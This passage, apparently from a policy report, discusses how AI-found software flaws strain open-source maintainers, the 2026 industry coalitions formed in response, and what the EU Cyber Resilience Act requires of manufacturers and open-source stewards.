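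The credits help maintainers find flaws and draft fixes, but they don't pay anyone to review the drafts. At Haynes's $100 an hour, the $4 million in cash would buy 40,000 hours, or 20 people for a year. That is about nine hours for each of the 4,458 flaws that Anthropic had reported by November and knew of no patch for. The recipients have many other uses for the money, and other finders are sending reports too.

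After the PHP emergency, Quintin (2026) argued in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, that corporations should contribute people as well as money. Staff time may be worth more than money to an overloaded project if the staff stay long enough to learn the code. An engineer who comes for only a month takes up the maintainers' time for much of that month.

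Some evidence suggests that clear responsibility helps on the users' side. In the OpenSSF survey, 43% of teams with a dedicated person or group for AI threats fixed most new alerts right away, compared with 23% of teams without one. Better-funded companies are more likely to have such a role, so the role itself may not explain the difference.

### The coalitions of 2026

The need for coordination was clear by summer. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained in May that the kernel's private security list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because people with the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. OpenSSL's developers said in August that their security inbox was getting roughly 70 messages a month, up from about nine. Poireault (2026) reports both statements and lists the main responses in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*.

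| Programme | Organizer | Start (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Project Lightwell | IBM and Red Hat | May |
| Athena | Chainguard, a software security company | June |
| Akrites | Linux Foundation | June |
| Open Source Enterprise Resiliency Alliance | FINOS, the Linux Foundation's forum for finance | June |
| Open Secure AI Alliance | NVIDIA | July |
| Gold Eagle | US government | July |

Lightwell is backed by $5 billion, more than a thousand times what Anthropic gave in cash. It is meant for Red Hat's business customers, who need safe versions of the packages they run today. Banks asked Chainguard for something similar because they could find flaws with frontier models but weren't equipped to fix them. Gold Eagle is supposed to create a clearing house for flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure, which might reduce the duplicate reports that Torvalds described.

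Companies could save a lot of work by sharing repairs. If ten companies each maintained the same 40 private patches, they would spend a total of 9,600 hours a year on merges, while one team working for all of them would spend 960. But customers would get the repaired versions first, and everyone else would wait as before unless the team also sent its patches upstream.

No published figures yet seem to show that these programmes have shortened patch lag. The patch counts from Anthropic and Patch the Planet can't show this because neither has a comparison group. A useful measure would be the median number of days from report to release in the projects the coalitions support, before and after that support began.

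### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, puts legal duties on companies that supply hardware or software commercially in the EU. It came into force on 10 December 2024. The duty to report attacks began on 11 September 2026, and most of the other duties begin on 11 December 2027.

A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product has 24 hours to send the authorities a first warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notice. A final report is due 14 days after a remedy is available. These rules also cover products sold before the Act took effect. A company that makes routers that contain PHP, and learned in October 2026 of attacks on them through PHP2Shell, would already have had to report them.

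From December 2027, a manufacturer must also handle flaws throughout a support period, normally at least five years, and provide free security updates. It must check the outside components it uses, including open-source ones. If it finds a flaw in one, it must tell the component's maintainer, repair its own product, and share the code for any fix it has written with the maintainer. The most serious breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

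The duty to share fixes could mean fewer patches stay inside the companies that wrote them. It could also give maintainers more code to review, since the Act requires manufacturers to send their fixes but can't require anyone upstream to accept them.

Manufacturers must also list their products' components, but the list need only cover top-level dependencies. The list for a product built on vLLM could name vLLM and leave out UCX, so it might not help with the flaws that are hardest to trace.

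An AI lab that distributes an app in the EU would probably count as the app's manufacturer under the Act. The same wouldn't be true of the software on its training servers, because the lab doesn't supply that software to anyone. The Act therefore protects a lab's customers more directly than the lab itself, although better maintenance of a shared library would help both.

The Act has lighter rules for *open-source software stewards*, organizations that give sustained support to open-source projects meant for commercial use. The Apache Software Foundation is a likely example. A steward must have a written security policy that encourages people to report flaws, and must cooperate with the authorities. If it takes part in developing the software, it must also report flaws that attackers are exploiting. Authorities can't fine stewards for breaking these rules.

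A volunteer who publishes a library outside any business has no duties under the Act. If that volunteer never answers a report, the manufacturer still has to repair its own product, and a private patch may be the only way to do it.
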